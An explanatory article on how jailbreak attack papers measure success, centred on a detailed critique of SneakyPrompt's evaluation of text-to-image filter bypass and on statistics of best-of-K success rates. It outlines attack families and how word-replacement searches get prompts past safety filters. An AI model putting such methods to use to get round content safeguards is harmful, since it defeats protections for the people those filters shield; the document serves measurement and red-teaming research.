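# How jailbreak attack papers evaluate their methods: research questions, baselines, hyperparameters and image-quality scores

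## What a jailbreak attack paper measures

Companies that build generative AI models try to keep them from producing certain content, such as sexual pictures of real people or instructions for violence. They train the model to refuse, and often add separate programs that block suspicious requests or results. A jailbreak attack alters a request so that the system produces the forbidden content anyway. Researchers have published many such attacks since 2023. Some target language models, which answer in text, and others target text-to-image models, which create pictures from written descriptions. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 272 papers on attacks, defences and test sets for language-model prompts. Its title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security.

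A jailbreak attack paper usually introduces one new attack and reports how often it worked, on which systems, how it compared with rival methods, and what resources it required. Readers tend to remember one percentage, but its meaning depends on a series of decisions by the experimenters. The easiest way to see those decisions is to follow a single request through the system.

### A request for a picture

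The *base prompt* is the harmful request before an attack changes it. A *safety filter* blocks prompts or generated images that it classifies as unsafe. The *target model* is the model under attack together with any safety filters around it.

*SNEAKYPROMPT* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early automated attack on text-to-image systems. Some of its tests used a filter that blocked cats and dogs, to spare readers the unsafe images such tests usually produce. The example here uses the same rule: the system must never draw a cat, and the base prompt asks for a cat asleep on a windowsill.

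The prompt first goes through a text filter, which may be a list of forbidden words or a classifier trained on labelled examples. Researchers who run an open model such as Stable Diffusion on their own machines choose this filter themselves, and may use none. Those who test a commercial service get whatever filter the company has installed, often without knowing what it is.

If the prompt gets through, the generator turns it into a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing the noise. The *random seed*, a number that fixes the random choices in a run, sets the starting noise. The same prompt with a new seed gives a different cat, perhaps one that the next filter will miss, so the evaluator has to decide how many pictures to draw per prompt and whether to hold the seed fixed. For this reason, Yang and colleagues report both *one-time* success, which means that their search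 has just found a working prompt, and *re-use* success, which means that the same prompt works again with a new seed.

The picture then goes through an image filter. The filter that ships with Stable Diffusion computes how similar the picture is to each of 17 forbidden concepts and blocks it if any similarity exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold would lower the attack's score even if the attack and the generator stayed the same.

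Images that get past the guard go back to the user, and a *judge* (a person, rule or model) then decides whether each one shows a cat. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of judge in use: human raters, trained classifiers, general-purpose language models such as GPT-4, and simple rules. The classifiers include Stable Diffusion's own safety filter, so the same *image detector* (a classifier that labels a generated image safe or unsafe) can be the guard in one study and the judge in another. It should not be both in the same study, because every image that got past the guard would already be labeled "safe" and the attack would score zero.

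The *bypass rate* is the share of prompts that get past a safety filter, so a system with several filters has several bypass rates. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test of cultural blind spots in image safety, puts every request through a text filter and an image filter. With one version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, 92.1% of the ordinary comparison prompts passed the text filter, 91.4% passed the image filter, and 83.6% passed both.

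Commercial systems add more layers. OpenAI's safety document for one product, the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, describes a policy check by a language model before generation starts and a monitor that inspects the input text and images, then the finished picture. OpenAI tested this arrangement on a fixed set of prompts it had written to provoke violations. For one of the two models in the release, 77.0% of the prompts produced a safe image, the system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe image that would have reached the user. The bypass rate would be about 78% if every returned image counted as a bypass, but about 1% if only unsafe images did. Neither figure measures how the system would fare against an attacker who rewrites a prompt after each refusal, because the test prompts were fixed in advance.

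### A request for text

The process is shorter for a language model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), another systematization survey, describes it in three steps. The attack transforms a base prompt P into a new prompt P′, the model M returns a response R = M(P′), and the judge returns true or false based on R and the original P. The judge is given P because the attack may have changed the wording so much that P′ no longer shows what the attacker wanted.

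A few pages later, though, the paper's definition of the success rate gives the judge the altered prompt instead. This is probably a slip, but it matters which text the judge receives. When Hong and colleagues rescored the same outputs after giving the judge different descriptions of the forbidden behaviour, the measured success rate changed.

The evaluator also chooses the model's settings. *Temperature* controls how random a language model's output is. At zero, the model takes the most likely continuation at each step and gives much the same answer every time. At higher values it sometimes takes unlikely ones, so a request it usually refuses may occasionally get an answer. The system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) and the maximum reply length matter too. Hong and colleagues fixed the temperature at zero and capped replies at 512 tokens,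 or word pieces. They record the model, attack, defence, prompt sample and judge for every result because, they write, "Changing any element changes the security question."

The number in the abstract is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of base prompts for which the judge finds that the attack succeeded, under a stated rule for counting attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading, because it suggests a share of attacks when papers report a share of goals met. Papers use "ASR" for both a *one-shot* rate, which counts success on a single output, and a *best-of-K* rate, which counts a base prompt as a success if at least one of K outputs works. If an experimenter makes ten attempts on each of 100 base prompts and exactly one attempt per prompt works, 10% of the attempts succeed but the best-of-10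 ASR is 100%.

### Four families of attack

Attacks differ in how they arrive at the altered prompt, and the difference decides what their costs look like.

- Search by query: the attacker submits candidate prompts to the target and uses its replies to choose the next ones.
- Gradient optimisation: the attacker uses the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the prompt make a forbidden answer more likely.
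- Rewriting by another model: a second language model rephrases the base prompt, often over several rounds.
- Fixed templates: the attacker puts every base prompt into the same ready-made wording.

The boundaries between attack types are loose. Xu and colleagues sort methods into seven types by their main mechanism, while Hong and colleagues let one method carry several labels. Attacks of the same type can also differ in the access they need. *White-box* attacks need access to the model's internals, which in practice means a model the attacker can run locally, while *black-box* attacks need only the ability to send prompts and read the outputs.

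These methods are difficult to compare because they use different resources. A *search budget* is the number of queries, optimisation steps or candidate outputs that an attack may use on one base prompt, and 500 optimisation steps on a local machine don't convert easily into 60 queries to a paid service. Xu and colleagues instead count elapsed time and tokens, including those used by any helper model. This makes comparison easier, but time depends on hardware, and a token from a small helper model costs far less than one from a large commercial model.

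### The parts of an evaluation section

Yang and colleagues organized their experiments around four *research questions*: how well the attack gets past various filters, how it compares with other methods, how its settings affect the results, and why it works. Each question corresponds to a claim they want to make, and the rest of the evaluation supplies the evidence.

The *prompt set* has to justify generalising from the requests tested to harmful requests as a whole. Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts, while I2P, a popular set for image models, holds 4,703 prompts taken from a real website, according to Liu and colleagues. Selection matters as much as size. To challenge both defences and attacks, Hong and colleagues built a 100-prompt test from 50 requests that often drew harmful answers without an attack and 50 that seldom did. An average over such a set partly reflects that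 even split.

Testing several *targets* supports the claim that a weakness is general rather than specific to one product. Commercial services are a problem here because their owners can change them at any time. Hong and colleagues treat their results on such services as measurements from a particular date.

A *baseline* is what the new attack has to beat: a rival method, the unmodified base prompt, or that same prompt submitted many times. The base prompt shows how much harmful output the model produces without an attack, and an attack deserves credit only for what it adds. If a model already answers 40% of the requests, an ASR of 50% is a gain of only 10 percentage points, which is small for a complicated method.

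According to Xu and colleagues, 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys used attack success rate (ASR) as their only metric for attacks. The researchers propose several more, including how well an attack transfers from one model to another and how stable it is. Their stability score measures the spread of success rates across different harmful prompts, and a smaller spread counts as better. This score can mislead on its own, because an attack that fails on every prompt has no spread and is therefore rated perfectly stable.

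The last part of the evaluation is the *hyperparameter study*. A hyperparameter is a setting that the experimenter chooses, such as a similarity threshold or the maximum number of search rounds. Experimenters rerun the attack with different values of it to support the claim that the headline result doesn't depend on one lucky choice.

### Success, fidelity and cost

Most of these metrics measure how often the attack succeeds, how faithfully the output still matches the original request, or how many resources the attack uses. An attack can easily improve on one of these by doing worse on another. The following example uses invented figures for three attacks on the earlier system that must not draw cats, each with the same 100 base prompts.

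| Attack | Base prompts with an image returned | Base prompts with a cat returned | Queries allowed per base prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a bowl of fruit instead | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Submit the base prompt unchanged, again and again | 98 | 98 | 400 |
| Rewrite the base prompt | 60 | 40 | 10 |

The first attack has a perfect bypass rate but is worthless, because a harmless prompt passes every filter. The second takes no ingenuity. If each submission has a 1% chance of slipping through, the chance that all 400 fail is about 2%, so around 98 of the 100 requests eventually produce a cat. The third, the rewriting attack, looks mediocre by comparison because it produces only forty cats, but it is limited to ten queries per request. With the same limit, the second attack would produce about ten. The table doesn't show which of the two is better at 400 queries, because nobody has run the rewriting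 attack for that long.

Image papers commonly use two scores to check that an image has kept its intended meaning. The CLIP score uses a neural network called CLIP to measure the similarity between an image and a text, or between two images. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images, and a lower value means that the sets are more alike. *PIXJAIL* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt eleven text-to-image attacks from their papers. Where a study requires the image to keep its meaning, *PIXJAIL* counts an attempt as a success only if it gets past the filter and its CLIP score reaches 0.26. Its plain bypass rate has no CLIP threshold, so two bypass rates can differ simply because one includes a test of meaning.

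An attack on a language model can disguise a request so thoroughly that the model no longer understands it. Hong and colleagues compared answers to the same requests with and without an attack. On the models they ran locally, the answer changed from harmful to harmless in 20.3% of cases after the attack rewrote the request. On commercial and other hosted models, this happened in 4.2% of cases. In some of those cases, the model had failed to understand the rewritten text. A low ASR may therefore result from misunderstood requests as well as from the model's safety behavior.

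### Proof that a weakness exists, and measurement

How much this matters depends on what the attack is for. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish two uses. Testers may want an existence proof, an example showing that the system can fail in a certain way. One genuine example is enough, so the judge has to be right only about that output, and the testers don't need a success rate. It matters little whether they picked the request by hand or needed a thousand attempts, although a developer deciding how urgently to act would want to know.

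The other use is comparison, such as showing that one attack is stronger than another or that a model is safer than its predecessor. The hand-picked requests and the thousand attempts matter a great deal here, because the other attack or model may have been tested without them. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize this second use, where most of the problems with jailbreak evaluations arise.

A single paper can claim both that an attack works and that it works better than others. Yang and colleagues reported that their attack got sensitive images out of DALL·E 2, a commercial image generator whose filter they could not inspect, and that no earlier method they knew of had done so. The images are enough to show that the filter can fail. Yang and colleagues also reported that their attack outperformed rival methods on Stable Diffusion. To judge that claim, a reader has to know whether the rivals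 were tested with the same number of queries, the same filter and the same rule for counting a success.

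## How attack papers test their own methods: the example of SneakyPrompt

Yang and colleagues posted a preprint on their attack, SneakyPrompt, in May 2023 and published a revised version at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major computer-security conference. SneakyPrompt targeted Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DALL·E 2, which are now several generations old, so its success rates are only of historical interest. Its evaluation still matters because later papers on text-to-image attacks copied its prompts, filters, metrics and even its similarity threshold.

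The attack replaces sensitive words in a base prompt and uses the target's responses to choose better replacements. It does this with reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which high-scoring choices become more likely. The evaluation follows the four research questions already mentioned.

### Effectiveness against seven filters

Besides the 200 unsafe prompts, Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 100 harmless ones about dogs and cats. They tested six filters on Stable Diffusion, and the seventh was DALL·E 2's own. The attack could send at most 60 queries per base prompt. Yang and colleagues give these results in the published version:

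| Filter | What it examines | Base prompts blocked | One-time bypass | Re-use bypass | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own | Image, against 17 text concepts | 63% | 100% | 69.35% | 9.51 |
| Keyword list | Prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Text classifier | Prompt | 94% | 78.84% | 100% | 19.65 |
| Image classifier | Image | 75% | 100% | 71.52% | 17.18 |
| CLIP-based image classifier | Image | 82% | 100% | 69.71% | 22.28 |
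| Dog/cat classifier | Image | 81% | 99.43% | 59.25% | 17.25 |
| DALL·E 2's own | Unknown | 100% | 57.15% | 100% | 24.49 |

The preprint has no column for blocked base prompts, and those figures change how the top row should be read. Stable Diffusion's own filter blocked only 63% of ChatGPT's unmodified unsafe prompts, so 37% got through without an attack. If the one-time rate covers all 200 prompts, the attack raised the bypass rate by 63 percentage points, from 37% to 100%.

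### Why success falls on re-use

Yang and colleagues explain that a text filter checks only the prompt, so a prompt that passed once will pass again until somebody updates the filter. An image filter checks a new picture for each new seed, and some of those pictures look unsafe enough to block. The table is consistent with this explanation, since the re-use rate stays at 100% for both text filters and drops to between 59% and 72% for the four filters that examine images.

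Selection adds to the drop from the one-time figure to the re-use figure. Suppose an image filter lets pictures from a certain prompt through 30% of the time. A search that generates pictures until one passes will record a success, but the next picture from that prompt still has only a 30% chance of passing. Only the one-time figure includes the lucky picture that ended the search.

The two rates also have different denominators, since Yang and colleagues re-used only the prompts that had already succeeded once. The text classifier can therefore have a re-use rate of 100% and a one-time rate of 78.84%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of searches that yield a prompt likely to work a second time. This combined rate is about 79% for the text classifier, 69% for Stable Diffusion's own filter and 59% for the dog/cat classifier. The text classifier was the strongest of the six Stable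 Diffusion filters by one-time rate, but by the combined rate only the keyword list is weaker.

This matters for the paper's side conclusion that larger filters, measured by number of parameters, resist the attack better on all metrics, for both one-time and re-use attacks. This same text classifier is the largest filter, with about 67 million parameters, and every prompt that got past it once did so again when re-used. It is also the only trained text filter, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of reading text. Among the image filters, the CLIP-based classifier has about a tenth as many parameters as the ordinary image classifier, yet the attack needed more queries to get past it.

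DALL·E 2's filter may have worked mainly on the prompt, since the re-use rate was 100% and an image filter would probably have caught some of the new pictures. This is an inference, as Yang and colleagues list the filter's type as unknown.

### The baseline table

Yang and colleagues compared SneakyPrompt with other methods on Stable Diffusion with its own filter. Three of the baselines are simpler search methods that they wrote. Three more, TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE, are older attacks designed to fool text classifiers. Yang and colleagues also tested hand-made prompts from two earlier papers, by Rando and colleagues and by Qu and colleagues, and an automatic prompt optimiser by Maus and colleagues.

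| Method | One-time bypass | Re-use bypass | Mean queries | Main mismatch with SneakyPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100% | 69.35% | 9.51 | |
| Brute-force search | 100% | 61.35% | 1,094.05 | Limit of 5,000 queries, not 60 |
| Beam search | 87.42% | 46.31% | 405.26 | Limit of 5,000 queries, not 60 |
| Greedy search | 78.21% | 37.14% | 189.38 | Limit of 5,000 queries, not 60 |
| TextFooler | 99.20% | 29.01% | 27.56 | Different goal, default settings |
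| TextBugger | 100% | 38.65% | 41.45 | Different goal, default settings |
| BAE | 93.57% | 26.85% | 43.31 | Different goal, default settings |
| Rando and colleagues | | 33.30% | | Different prompts, no search |
| Qu and colleagues | | 41.17% | | Different prompts, no search |
| Maus and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 5,000 | Different goal |

Brute force is the closest match to SneakyPrompt. It uses the same base prompts, filter and similarity threshold, but picks replacements at random. It also reaches 100% one-time success, so SneakyPrompt's only advantage on that measure is that it needs about 115 times fewer queries, which saves a lot of money for anyone who pays per image. The table doesn't show how often brute force would succeed within 60 queries, so readers can't tell whether SneakyPrompt succeeds more often with the same number of queries. It also doesn't show how much of the reduction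 in queries comes from reinforcement learning, because SneakyPrompt also has rules for stopping early, and Yang and colleagues credit both.

It is unclear whether the reported query averages include failed searches, and the difference this makes grows with the failure rate. Greedy search failed on about 22% of prompts. If each failed search had run to its limit of 5,000 queries, the failures alone would have pushed the average above 1,000, but the table reports 189. Either the average leaves out failed searches or those searches stopped early. SneakyPrompt's average of 24.49 queries for DALL·E 2 is ambiguous in the same way, because 43% of its searches failed there, and at 60 queries each the failures alone would have pushed the average higher than that.

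TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE ran with the default settings of a public software library. They were built to change a text classifier's verdict and don't use pictures, whereas SneakyPrompt checks each picture against the base prompt as it searches. They still nearly match SneakyPrompt on one-time success, but they fall far behind on re-use. Yang and colleagues explain that small edits and synonyms stop working when the seed changes. That is plausible, but SneakyPrompt's inventors chose its settings themselves, and the experiment doesn't test whether different settings would have helped the other three methods.

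The hand-made prompts are the weakest comparison. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues say that the manual method of Rando and colleagues is hard to reproduce on a large scale, so they used the example prompts from that paper, once for the one-time rate and five times for the re-use rate. They called the examples too few to compute FID. The preprint lists a one-time rate of 33.30% and a re-use rate of 23.51%. The published version lists 33.30% as the re-use rate, omits 23.51%, and includes an FID value. Whichever figure is right, it comes from a handful of examples on other subjects, whereas SneakyPrompt's comes from 200 base prompts.

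The method by Maus and colleagues scored zero after 5,000 queries per prompt. The preprint lists it among works that are not about the security of safety filters, so the score is weak evidence of how well the method does the task it was designed for.

The table has no row for the base prompts with no attack. The 37% of base prompts that passed Stable Diffusion's filter unchanged would be a natural reference point. TextFooler and BAE have lower re-use rates than that, and greedy search and TextBugger are level with it or barely above, so these baselines may add nothing on a second try. However, Yang and colleagues don't specify whether they ran the attacks on all the base prompts or only on the blocked ones. If they used only blocked prompts, the comparison is unfair to the baselines, because those are the prompts the filter catches most easily.

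In the published version, Yang and colleagues also added a filter that blocks any prompt with a non-English word and restricted SneakyPrompt to common English words. SneakyPrompt's re-use rate on Stable Diffusion fell from 69.35% to 65.51%, and its average number of queries rose from 9.51 to 12.65. The one-time success rate of TextBugger, which often misspells words, fell from 100% to 36.38%. The test compares a version of SneakyPrompt adapted to the filter with an unchanged TextBugger.

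On DALL·E 2, SneakyPrompt reached 57.15%, TextBugger reached 1%, and all the other outside methods scored zero. The gap is too wide for small mismatches in settings to explain. Still, Yang and colleagues don't report how many queries the outside methods used on DALL·E 2, so a reader can't tell how thoroughly each one was tested.

### Four settings and three costs

The hyperparameter study varies four settings. FID here compares the attack's images with pictures that Stable Diffusion made from the unsafe prompts without a filter, so lower is better for the attacker. (Whether FID values from different sets of images can be compared at all is a separate problem.)

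| Change | Re-use bypass | FID, one-time images | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score candidates by text alone, not by the generated image | 69.35% → 55.25% | 108.31 → 149.21 | 9.51 → 2.18 |
| Use the target's exact text encoder | 69.35% → 68.87% | 108.31 → 97.25 | 9.51 → 9.60 |
| Raise the similarity threshold from 0.22 to 0.30 | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Enlarge the search space | Rises | Little change | Rises |

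By default, SneakyPrompt's reward function compares the generated image with the base prompt, which takes one query per candidate. The alternative compares the candidate prompt with the base prompt on the attacker's machine and queries the target only when a candidate looks promising. This cuts queries by more than three quarters, but one-time success falls to 96.42%, re-use success drops by 14 points, and the images match the original request less closely.

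However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. According to the paper's list of settings, the alternative also ran with a different threshold, a limit of 30 queries and a much smaller search space. The paper's results show that a smaller search space lowers re-use success, so some of the 14 points may not be due to the reward.

The attacker needs a local text encoder, a program that turns a prompt into a list of numbers, to stand in for the target's. Using the target's own encoder instead improved FID but barely changed the success rate or the number of queries. This supports the claim that the attack works without knowledge of the target's internals, at least when the stand-in belongs to the same CLIP family.

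SneakyPrompt stops searching once an image's similarity to the base prompt reaches a set threshold. Yang and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.22 to 0.30 and used 0.26 in their other experiments. A higher threshold gives images closer to the original request but takes more queries. It also lowers re-use success, because the filter is more likely to classify an image as unsafe when it closely matches an unsafe request. An experimenter can therefore raise the bypass rate by accepting images that match the request less closely.

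Oddly, the one-time rate stayed the same across the whole range. When Yang and colleagues removed the filter and generated images from the unmodified prompts, the average similarity was 0.298. A threshold of 0.30 is higher than that average, so some searches should have missed it. When a search runs out of queries, SneakyPrompt returns the best image it has found, so the one-time rate probably counts prompts as successes even when their images never reached the threshold.

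The last setting, the search space, limits the length of the replacement pieces. Across the five values tested, the number of candidates for each position grew from 625 to 48,095. Having more candidates increased both re-use success and the number of queries. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer pieces also dilute the unsafe part of the prompt.

The default rows in the tables for the reward function and the text encoder match the main result to the second decimal. The study therefore shows how the attack behaves around its chosen settings on the same data that produced the main result. It cannot show whether those settings would also have been a good choice for unseen prompts. Testing that would have required setting some prompts aside.

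### The explanation

To explain the attack, Yang and colleagues looked at each filter's internal score, scaled so that anything above 0.5 counts as unsafe. Across five filters, the average scores for base prompts, or the images made from them, ranged from 0.546 to 1.000. After the attack, the averages ranged from 0.000 to 0.482. Average similarity to the base prompt was 0.267 to 0.289, compared with 0.298 for uncensored images.

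Most of these results follow from the design. A prompt gets past a filter when its score falls below the cutoff, so the lower scores give the same information as the bypass rate. The search also looks for a similarity of at least 0.26, so averages above 0.26 are expected. The scores do show that many prompts passed only narrowly. For the text classifier and the CLIP-based image classifier, the averages after the attack were 0.482 and 0.473, just below the cutoff. A slightly stricter cutoff might have stopped many of these prompts, although the attack could have searched again under the new rule. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

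### Dividing by what?

In the preprint, Yang and colleagues define the bypass rate as the number of prompts that get past the filter and keep their unsafe meaning, "divided by the total number of queries." Taken literally, this definition can't produce their results. A search that finds one working prompt after 9.51 queries on average would have a bypass rate of 1/9.51, or about 10.5%, but the table lists 100%. By the same calculation, brute force would score about 0.09%.

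Yang and colleagues changed the wording for the published version but left SneakyPrompt's rates as they were. The denominator is now "the total number of adversarial prompts," which is consistent with a rate of 100% if each search returns one prompt. But the definition no longer requires the image to keep its meaning. The filter under attack therefore also determines whether the attack succeeded, so when a prompt is re-used, a new image that passes because it happens to be harmless counts as a bypass.

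Even the corrected denominator doesn't fully explain the reported rates. With 200 base prompts and one outcome each, every rate should be a multiple of 0.5%, but 57.15% and 78.84% are not. The figures could be averages over several runs, or the denominator could be some other number, but the definition mentions neither possibility.

Later papers changed the meaning of "bypass rate". Dong, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*, present JailFuzzer, an attack in which language models rewrite the prompt. They reuse SneakyPrompt's two prompt sets, six Stable Diffusion filters and threshold of 0.26. They count an attack as successful only if it meets the threshold, and they attribute that rule to SneakyPrompt, although SneakyPrompt's published definition of the bypass rate doesn't include it.

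Dong and colleagues also seem to use a different denominator. They report one-time rates of 88.30%, 87.77% and 89.89% against the text classifier on three versions of Stable Diffusion. No whole number of successes out of 200 gives those figures, but 166, 165 and 169 out of 188 do, and 188 is 94% of 200, the share of base prompts that this classifier blocked in SneakyPrompt's table. They probably left out the prompts that needed no attack. Doing so changes the result by about a percentage point for this filter, but could change it much more for one that blocks only 63% of base prompts.

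Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduce PromptTune, another rewriting attack, in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*. Three of the five authors also worked on SneakyPrompt, but this paper defines the bypass rate as the fraction of 100 test prompts that get past the filter, with no condition on meaning. Unlike SneakyPrompt, it also reports the rate for unmodified prompts. On one prompt set, 53% of unmodified prompts passed the image filter, and the basic version of PromptTune raised that to 75%. Against a keyword filter on the same set, the rate rose from 9% to 70%. The attack therefore added 22 percentage points against the image filter and 61 against the keyword filter, although the final rates were similar.

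The number of attempts also affects the rate. Jiang and colleagues found that the rate for a fine-tuned version of PromptTune against a text filter rose from 71% with one attempt per base prompt to 98% with ten.

*JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports separate success rates for the text and image stages. The text rate covers all adversarial prompts. The image rate covers only prompts that passed the text filter, and it counts a prompt as successful if at least one of its N images passes the image filter and is classified as unsafe by a separate detector. The paper defines the overall rate as the product of the two. For its own attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with eight images per prompt, 94.25% times 46.65% is 44.0%, close to the reported 43.15%. For the baseline QFA, 37.00% times 28.65% is 10.6%, but the paper reports 25.30% and uses that figure for comparison in its abstract. The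 stated formula would give the paper's attack a larger lead over QFA than the paper claims, so the discrepancy doesn't favor its own attack, but at least one column doesn't follow its definition.

*Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested 150 prompts and reported the bypass rate separately from the attack success rate. Its own attack had a bypass rate of 75.33% against one text filter with all three image generators, because the generator doesn't affect that rate. With one image per prompt, the attack's success rate according to one image detector was 42.67%, 25.33% or 18.67%, depending on the generator.

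| Study | Rate | What counts as success | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, preprint | Bypass rate | Passes filter and keeps unsafe meaning | Total queries, as worded |
| Yang and colleagues, published | One-time bypass rate | Passes filter | All adversarial prompts |
| Yang and colleagues, published | Re-use bypass rate | Passes filter again | Re-uses of prompts that succeeded once |
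| Dong and colleagues | One-time bypass rate | Passes filter, CLIP score above 0.26 | All jailbreak prompts, as worded; the text-classifier figures fit blocked base prompts only |
| Dong and colleagues | Re-use bypass rate | Passes filter with a random seed | Prompts that succeeded once |
| Jiang and colleagues | Bypass rate | Passes filter | All 100 test prompts, including any that pass unmodified |
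| Zheng and colleagues | Text attack success rate | Passes text filter | All adversarial prompts |
| Zheng and colleagues | Image attack success rate | At least one of N images passes the image filter and a detector labels it unsafe | Prompts that passed the text filter |
| Zheng and colleagues | Attack success rate | Passes both stages | All adversarial prompts |
| Li and colleagues | Bypass rate | Passes text filter | All 150 prompts, judging by the figures |
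| Li and colleagues | Attack success rate | Image detector labels the output unsafe, with one or four images per prompt | All 150 prompts, judging by the figures |

A reader who wants to compare these rates has to go back to the counts, which the papers seldom print.

### What the inventors of an attack can establish

The pictures from DALL·E 2 prove that the attack can work, regardless of who produced them. The comparison between SneakyPrompt and brute force is also fairly solid, because the same people ran both searches on the same prompts and filter, and a 115-fold difference in efficiency leaves room for considerable error.

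Claims about other people's methods are harder to establish this way. The inventors of an attack know which of its settings matter, and they choose the prompts, the filters and the rule for success. They know less about a competing attack and have less reason to spend weeks improving it. Even without bad faith, a competing attack that is run once with default settings, on a task it wasn't designed for, will usually look worse than it could, and the resulting table won't show by how much.

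One team also cannot easily show that a weakness is general. The conference reviewers accepted the SneakyPrompt paper but noted that it tested only one closed filter, DALL·E 2's. Yang and colleagues agreed that testing more would have strengthened the paper, but said that many other services had no well-documented programming interface or charged too much.

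## Statistical theory: when two success rates can be compared

In a table of success rates, a higher number shows a better attack only if all the numbers measure the same thing accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues set out what this requires in a NeurIPS 2025 position paper. They draw on statistics and on the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things that are hard to define.

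The main analogy is a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on the standard one. These percentages are facts about the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat them as estimates of survival rates in a wider population. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated an *estimand*. To call the new treatment "superior", the doctors also have to argue that three-year survival is the right thing to compare, and that side effects or cost don't outweigh the gain in survival.

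Researchers who report 65% for their own attack and 40% for a rival take the same steps, usually without spelling them out.

### What a success rate estimates

Three things define the estimand behind an attack success rate:

- The *success criterion* is the definition of a harmful output. The judge in an experiment only approximates it.
- The *distribution of goals* is the population of harmful requests that the result should apply to. The base prompts are a sample from it.
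- The *attack conditions* cover the attacker's access, the search budget, the target's settings and any other constraints.

Experimenters also need a rule for turning several attempts into one verdict per base prompt, such as one-shot or best-of-K.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two requirements that together make a comparison meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two estimands would be worth comparing if we knew both exactly. A trial that compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would fail this requirement, no matter how many patients it enrolled. *Measurement validity* means that the reported rates accurately reflect the estimands. A trial could fail this requirement by missing more deaths in one group than in the other.

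A precise criterion can still be a poor measure of safety. For example, if researchers defined an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus", they could apply the definition without error but would learn nothing about whether the responses were harmful.

Papers can easily end up comparing success rates that measure different things. They often report that a model is more vulnerable in one risk area, such as adult content, than in another, such as hate speech. Since nobody has matched the difficulty of the prompts, one set may be much harder than the other. The comparison would make more sense if each set were a sample of what real users ask, because the two rates would then describe how often the system produces harmful content in ordinary use.

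When an attack puts every request into the same template, some researchers try many templates and report the best one's success rate on the same prompts they used to choose it. Others test the chosen template on new prompts. The first method usually gives a higher number, because the best template's score is partly luck. If researchers tested 20 templates that all had a true success rate of 50%, each on its own sample of 50 prompts, the best would score about 63% on average.

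*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how an attack's success rate depends on the attack conditions. It reports tests of PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, with three versions of that model's instructions. Against Mistral-7B, the best version succeeded on 69% of requests, but for 88% of requests at least one of the three versions succeeded. The 69% rate applies to an attacker who already knows which version is best, while one who tries all three reaches 88% by making more attempts.

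### The effect of more attempts

Suppose that each attempt on a base prompt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392, although the attack itself is no better. The 392 comes from a published comparison, criticized by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which the new attack got 392 responses per prompt and the baseline got one.

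This formula applies to one prompt at a time, but a reported success rate is an average over many prompts. The average one-shot rate isn't enough to predict the best-of-K rate. The invented cases below all have an average one-shot rate of 20%.

| How p varies across prompts | One-shot | Best-of-10 | Best-of-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of prompts always succeed, the rest never do | 20% | 20% | 20% |
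| Half have p = 0.4, half have p = 0 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Half have p = 0.39, half have p = 0.01 | 20% | 54% | 70% |
| Every prompt has p = 0.2 | 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% |

In the top row, extra attempts don't help because the prompts that fail once will always fail. The two middle rows differ only in that the prompts with no chance of success in the first have a very small chance in the second. That small change raises the best-of-50 rate by 20 points. Results at large budgets therefore depend heavily on prompts with a very small chance of success, which a one-shot test barely measures. The bottom row comes from putting the average rate into the formula. This gives the highest best-of-K rate possible for that average, so it overestimates the actual rate whenever prompts differ in their chance of success.

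The spread can also reverse a ranking. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals succeeded less often than one that uses a specially trained model to extend the prompt. By 15 attempts the random attack was ahead, and after 1,000 its success rate was 92.6%, against 75.2% for the other.

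Running 1,000 attempts per prompt takes a lot of computation, so Feng and colleagues also tested a way to predict the result from 100. The simple method estimates p for each prompt from the share of attempts that worked, then applies the formula. Its predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average and were never too high. They can be too low because, when all 100 attempts fail, the method sets p to zero and predicts that the prompt will never work. A prompt with p = 0.005 has a 61% chance of failing all 100 attempts, but a more than 99% chance of working at least once in 1,000.

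Feng and colleagues cut the average error to 1.7 points by fitting a smooth curve to the spread of p across prompts. The curve applies only to the combination of attack, target, judge and prompt set it was fitted to.

All these calculations assume that attempts on a given prompt are independent and have the same chance of success. This is reasonable when an experimenter submits the same prompt repeatedly with fresh random seeds, but wrong for a language model at temperature zero, where 100 attempts may produce nearly identical answers.

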